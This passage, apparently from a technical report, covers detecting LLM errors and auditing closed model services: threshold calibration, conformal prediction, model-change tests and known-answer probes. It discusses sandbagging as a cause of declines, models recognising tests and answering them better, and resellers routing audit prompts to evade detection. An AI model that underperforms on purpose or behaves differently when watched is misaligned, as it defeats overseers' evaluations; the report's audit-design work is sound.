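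Srey and colleagues trained probes on short benchmark questions and used them to check single claims in long texts about people, films, cities and other subjects. Probes that used compact features could still compete with probes trained on a few labelled claims from the new texts, and with methods that need the model to answer repeatedly, although results varied. Such a probe is a reasonable starting point when an operator has no labels for the new texts yet.

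Moving a detector to another model is harder. In a small pilot, *CHORD* (2026) trained three detectors on the activations of one eight-billion-parameter model and applied them to two other models, where their performance fell almost to chance. This is unsurprising, because the same position in two models' activations can mean different things. An operator can avoid the problem by keeping the probe on the model it was trained on and having that model read the other model's text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes used this way also detect fabrications in other models' writing.

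### Moving a threshold to new data

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested thresholds separately from rankings. They chose a target share of errors to catch, found the threshold that met it on 500 calibration questions, and measured how much the share caught on 1,000 test questions differed from the target. They then averaged this difference over all targets from 0 to 1. The average is 0 if the thresholds meet every target, and 0.5 if they are so misplaced that the detector flags everything.

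The table shows the average difference on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with thresholds from TriviaQA itself and from GSM8K's school mathematics.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, trivia threshold | Llama 3 8B, maths threshold | GPT-4o-mini, trivia threshold | GPT-4o-mini, maths threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Average token log probability | 0.030 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.049 |
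| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.035 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.142 |
| Spread of activations over repeated answers | 0.040 | 0.295 | – | – |

With a difference of 0.255, an operator who aims to catch 70% of the errors might catch only 45%, or might catch 95% with many more false alarms, and the measure does not distinguish these cases. Only 4 of the 19 methods, including semantic entropy, kept the difference below 0.10 in every test on trivia. Thresholds chosen on another set of factual questions usually transferred better than those chosen on mathematics.

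However, a stable threshold doesn't make a detector useful. Random scores with the same spread on every data set would have a difference close to 0 but catch errors only by chance. An operator also needs to check the ranking.

Correcting a model's confidence on one data set can also worsen its calibration on another, as temperature scaling did on the advertising data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that learns how token probabilities relate to agreement among repeated answers. The method was well calibrated on familiar data, but when it was trained on one mathematics data set and applied to another, it did worse than the uncorrected probabilities.

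### Earlier messages and hostile instructions

Bakman and colleagues also placed three earlier questions and answers before each new question. This hardly affected the ranking of most methods, but a method based on attention patterns got worse. One or two typing errors in the question also had little effect on the ranking of most methods. Three short exchanges are a mild test, however, and comparisons of several detector families on very long inputs are hard to find.

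An instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation did more damage, lowering the performance of several methods, especially those that use token probabilities on GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compare repeated answers were less affected. An adversary who knows which detector an operator uses can search for inputs that defeat it, so tests against fixed attacks like this instruction overstate robustness.

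### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold so that a chosen kind of error stays below a chosen rate. Researchers often use it to build a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability, but it can also limit false alarms. Suppose an operator will accept a false-alarm rate of 10%:

1. Collect n answers that people have checked and found to be right, here 99.
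2. Sort their suspicion scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the target error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.10, k is 90.
4. Flag any new answer whose score is higher than this 90th smallest score.

This works because a new right answer from the same source as the 99 old ones is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when their scores are ranked together. Its score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10%. This holds for any model and any distribution of scores.

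The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With any one set of 99 answers, the long-run rate will usually be between 5% and 16%. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed errors. A random score would satisfy it and catch only 10% of the wrong answers. To limit misses to 10% instead, the operator would collect 99 wrong answers and flag every answer that scores at or above the 10th smallest of their scores.

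### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The guarantee requires the new answer to be equally likely to hold any place in the ranking. If a new supplier's part codes raise the scores of right answers so that 30% exceed the old threshold, the false-alarm rate is 30%. A higher error rate alone would not break this guarantee, because the calibration set contains only right answers.

Jaeger and colleagues tested a related guarantee, which uses a threshold meant to keep the error rate among accepted images below 15%. The guarantee held on familiar images but began to fail as they corrupted the images more heavily. Requiring more statistical confidence when setting the threshold made the guarantee hold under somewhat heavier corruption.

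An operator can correct for some known shifts. The standard method, which Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019 and *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) cites, gives each calibration case the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p(x) is how common an input is in the calibration data and q(x) is how common it is in the new conditions. The threshold is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, counting the new case's own weight.

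Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration answers came from short requests and 9 from long ones, and the new requests are half short and half long. Each answer to a short request gets a weight of 0.50/0.909, or 0.55, and each answer to a long request gets 0.50/0.091, or 5.5. The nine answers to long requests then carry half the total weight, and the weighted set is only about as informative as 33 equally weighted answers.

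The correction requires the operator to know the weights or estimate them from new inputs. It also requires that the same kind of input still produce the same kind of scores, which would no longer be true after an update to the model. Finally, the calibration data must contain every kind of input that occurs in use. If the data include no 100-turn conversations, reweighting cannot correct for them.

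Otherwise, the operator has to check new answers and set the threshold again. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a threshold certified on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, rejected every answer from a Qwen and a Gemma model on the science questions of ARC. Rejecting every answer avoids errors but makes the system useless. Moving from one set of factual questions to TriviaQA also led to no accepted answers, however many TriviaQA examples the researchers added. The error limit may have been unattainable on TriviaQA, in which case changing the threshold would not have helped.

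The same work found that fewer than 50 new examples are too few to certify a threshold. The confidence limit for streams without false alarms applies here too. With 25 accepted answers, all correct, the upper limit on the error rate is still 11.3%, above a 10% target. To meet that target, the operator needs at least 29 accepted answers if none is wrong and 46 if one is.

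## What can be known when only the outputs are visible?

Resetting a detector's threshold requires new answers that someone has checked. A customer of a closed model can often check a sample, but can't see how the model produced the answers. Suppose a customer of the warehouse assistant checked 100 answers in June and another 100 in September, and found 95 right in June but only 80 in September. The wrong answers were fluent and confidently worded, and most came late in long conversations. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 24 percentage points.

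### Four explanations for one pattern

At least four explanations fit these results:

- **Degraded reasoning:** September's conversations were longer, and the model loses track in long conversations.
- **Harder tasks:** September's questions involve more parts and more entries, especially late in a conversation. The model would have got them wrong in a short conversation too.
- **A changed model or setting:** The provider switched to a smaller model or lowered the reasoning effort, which does most harm on long problems.
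- **Deliberate underperformance:** The model is sandbagging on long requests, because of its training or a hidden instruction.

The customer can investigate each one, but none of the available tests is conclusive.

| Explanation | What the customer can try | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded reasoning | Ask the late questions again in a short context | A model instructed to do badly in long conversations would improve too |
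| Harder tasks | Ask June's questions again | A lower score shows that difficulty isn't the only cause, but an equal score could come from training on June's questions |
| Changed model or setting | Compare new output samples with stored ones | The change may have nothing to do with the errors |
| Deliberate underperformance | Disguise the requests so that they no longer match the suspected trigger | The customer has to guess the trigger |

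Deliberate underperformance is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a model that can give the right answer can also give the same wrong answer as a struggling model. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which models underperformed selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers had prompted or trained them to do so.

### Estimating accuracy without checking answers

In general, the customer can't work out the system's accuracy in September from June's checked answers and September's unchecked requests alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this for classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose someone knew exactly pₛ(x, y), how often input x and right answer y occurred together in the checked data, and pₜ(x), how common each input is now. They could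 calculate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if they also knew pₜ(y|x), the probability that y is now the right answer to x, or could derive it from an assumption about the shift.

For yes-or-no questions, if two different versions of pₜ(y|x) both fit the evidence, there is a classifier whose accuracy the evidence can't determine. It answers "yes" wherever the first version gives "yes" a higher probability than the second does, and "no" everywhere else. This classifier is more accurate if the first version is true than if the second is.

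Suppose the assistant reads delivery reports and calls a shipment damaged whenever the report mentions a dent. In June, half of the shipments were damaged. Reports mentioned a dent for 90% of the damaged shipments and 30% of the undamaged ones, so the assistant was right 80% of the time. By September, the share of reports mentioning a dent had risen from 60% to 84%.

| | Reports mentioning a dent | Shipments damaged | Accuracy |
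|---|---|---|---|
| June | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| September, if a report with a dent is as likely as before to mean damage | 84% | 65% | 77% |
| September, if damaged and sound shipments produce the same reports as before | 84% | 90% | 88% |

The first assumption for September is called covariate shift, and the second is called label shift. Both fit the reports equally well, but accuracy fell under one and rose under the other. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift.

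"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" proposes a method that often works in practice for estimating a model's error rate on unchecked answers. An engineer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of checked answers scoring below it equals their error rate, then counts how many new answers score below it. If 50 of 1,000 checked answers were wrong, the threshold goes just above the 50th lowest confidence score. If 120 of 1,000 new answers score below it, the estimated error rate is 12%. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the same threshold still matches the error rate after the shift, so the estimate would be too low if the model made more errors with high confidence.

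### Two worlds with identical outputs

Suppose a new supplier's part codes all end in 40, and nothing the assistant has read explains the number. It could mean that a crate holds 40 units, or it could be a colour code for a product that comes 12 to a crate. When the customer asks how many units arrived in each delivery, the assistant always multiplies the number of crates by 40. Every answer is right in the first case and wrong in the second, although the requests and replies are identical in both.

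Access to the model's internals doesn't remove this limit. The model has the same weights and reads the same text in both worlds, so its token probabilities and activations would be identical too. A probe trained on earlier mistakes might flag the answers because unfamiliar codes had often led to errors, but that correlation may no longer hold, and the probe would flag the answers equally in both worlds.

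The argument applies only when the right answer depends on something outside the input. A ledger's total follows from its entries, so the same entries can't have a different total in another world. For the ledger, pₜ(y|x) is already known, and anyone with the transcript and a suitable program can check every total. The question also contains all the information needed to check a long calculation or proof, so an outsider who can't check one lacks the time or skill.

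Access to the provider's systems can also help narrow down the cause of a decline. Someone inside could check whether the weights have changed, read the hidden instructions and look up the reasoning setting. Most of this information isn't in the activations. Anthropic traced the declines in Claude to server faults and product changes. An outsider with a perfect probe but no record of those changes might have missed these causes.

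### Testing for a changed model

A customer can test for a changed model by comparing its outputs with stored samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this in four steps:

1. Choose 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue.
2. Collect about 250 completions of up to 50 tokens from a trusted reference, or from the same service at an earlier date, and another 250 from the service under test.
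3. For completions of the same prompt, count the positions at which two texts match, and compute M = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the service) − 2 × (average match between them).
4. Shuffle the completions between the two groups many times and recompute M. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the original, report a difference.

If two reference texts match at 12 positions on average, two texts from the service also match at 12, and one text from each matches at 9, then M is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the two sources did not differ, M would be close to 0. In simulations with open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had compressed or whose outputs they had watermarked. It was much weaker at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision.

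Researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. But a difference doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On programming tasks, the measured distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variance in how much their accuracy differed.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial resellers of commercial models. The test flagged one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on both mathematics and science questions. The paper also warns that passing does not prove a reseller serves the advertised model, because the test covers only the sampled outputs.

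Running such a test every hour would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Their own test costs 14 cents a year because it compares the average token probabilities of a single output token. They used it to monitor 189 services for more than four months. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, released token probabilities.

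A later method from an overlapping team needs only the output text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for short inputs for which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens. At a temperature of zero, a tiny change to the model can make it return the same one every time. They find these inputs by sending random tokens three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. They sample five such inputs 50 times each as a reference, and each later check takes three samples per input. If the model hasn't changed and the two tokens are equally likely, all three samples for one input will match about a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens for all five inputs is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand.

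In tests on altered versions of nine small open models, the method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with a ROC AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only outputs had a ROC AUC of 0.61 at the same cost. The team also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A provider's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters had started going to a different model with 14 billion.

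### Recent models, and why an alarm doesn't identify the cause

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The test prompts models to make simple choices, such as a letter, number or colour, because models differ in which answers they give most often. It uses five prompts, with 1,000 stored reference replies and 50 new replies for each.

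For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of replies. Suppose the reference model returned three colours 700, 200 and 100 times, while the service returned them 20, 20 and 10 times. The chi-squared statistic is 19.9, and a value that large would occur by chance about once in 20,000 tests. The method then combines the five prompts' p-values, giving most weight to the smallest. It treats any p-value below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so if the other four prompts gave unremarkable p-values of 0.5, the combined value would be about 0.0005, which is still low enough to raise an alarm.

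Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of the 16 models for another. Even the hardest substitution to detect, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, gave an average p-value of about 0.005. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

Changes to the settings also triggered the alarm when the model stayed the same. GPT-6 Sol failed every test when the researchers added a neutral persona or a long, neutral context. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the tests after minor changes, and sometimes passed all of them after a large change. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it's impossible to tell from the outputs alone whether another model, added tools or some other change to the service caused an alarm.

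Passing the test is also only limited evidence that the service hasn't changed. The auditor switches reasoning off or sets it to the lowest level, so the test would miss a cut in the default reasoning effort. A dishonest reseller could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, but its method needs a local copy of the reference model, which customers of closed models don't have.

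### Probes with known answers

The customer can check whether the answers have become worse by asking questions whose answers are already known. If the system answers 59 in a row correctly, the customer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%, because a system with a 5% error rate would have only a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of doing so. More generally, ruling out an error rate of e with 95% confidence requires n correct answers in a row, where n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e).

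| Wrong answers allowed | Questions to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The customer must choose a row before starting, because adding questions after each error until the system passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level. A good system is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some errors. A system with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of answering all 59 questions correctly, but an 87% chance of making no more than two errors in 124.

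The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Fifty-nine questions in one conversation are not independent, because an early mistake, such as crediting 40 crates to the wrong warehouse, can affect all the later answers. Each question needs its own conversation, which has to be 60 turns long to test the assistant at turn 60.

The questions must also resemble the real work. Suppose the assistant passes 59 short look-ups, but a tenth of its requests are long comparisons that nobody has tested. The test puts an upper bound of 5% on the error rate for look-ups, but the overall rate could be as high as 14.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%) if the assistant got every comparison wrong. A customer who wants the same assurance for both kinds of request needs 59 questions of each kind.

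Finally, the system must not treat the questions differently because they are tests. Models can often recognise tests. In one study that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished records of tests from records of real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. Suppose a system gets 20% of ordinary requests wrong but recognises 90% of test questions and answers those correctly. Its error rate on the test would be 2%, and it would have a 30% chance of answering 59 questions without a mistake. If it recognised none of the test questions, that chance would be about two in a million.

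Test questions are harder to recognize if the customer builds them from past requests. For a stock ledger, the customer could take an old conversation, change the quantities and use a program to calculate the new totals. The new quantities also prevent the model from reciting an answer it has seen before. The customer can mix these conversations with ordinary traffic, although a question that nobody would normally ask might still stand out.

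### How much access do auditors need?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who sees only outputs can't examine a system thoroughly. They distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities |
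| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results |

An auditor who sees only a system's outputs may miss rare failures, because there are too many possible inputs to test. The choice of questions can bias the results, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't study the parts of the system separately, for example to find out whether the model or a filter around it caused a refusal. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because its explanations often don't match the reasoning that produced the answer.

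White-box access lets an auditor search for harmful inputs more efficiently and look for information the model represents internally but doesn't use in its answers. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether hidden abilities appear. This can help detect deliberate underperformance, because a large gain after very little training would suggest that the model already had the ability. A small gain would not rule out a hidden ability, because the training might have failed to bring it out.

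Casper and colleagues report that outside audits of leading closed models relied mainly on black-box access up to January 2024. To protect trade secrets, they suggest letting auditors work at the developer's site or analyze the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides evidence about the specific system under audit, works for any type of model and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, so it is compatible with the case for deeper access. Konrad and colleagues disagree with that case more directly, since they consider it unnecessary to understand a model's internals when someone can check its outputs independently.

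The disagreement is partly about what an audit is for. An auditor can use questions with known answers to show that a stock assistant meets its required error rate on a defined kind of request, and seeing the activations would add little. But a test of 59 ordinary questions is poor evidence about a rare input that an attacker might find, and it can't explain a drop in performance. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on both of these problems, particularly for outside-the-box access, because records of changes to the service can distinguish between causes that produce the same outputs.

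### What the customer can establish

Suppose the warehouse customer repeats the 100 questions from June in September, in conversations of the original length, and the score falls from 95 to 81. Harder questions can't explain this drop. If a comparison of output samples also shows a difference, it becomes more likely that the model or a setting has changed, but the customer still doesn't know whether that change caused the errors or whether the underperformance was deliberate.

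The customer can still report that the service has become worse at these questions, and anyone with the questions and answers can check that claim as long as the service stays the same. This is enough to apply a functional standard, but a technical standard is harder to apply from outside. The customer can count the tokens they send. But if the provider promises to stop the model when its internal uncertainty passes a limit, the customer can't verify what the uncertainty was or whether the limit was ever enforced.
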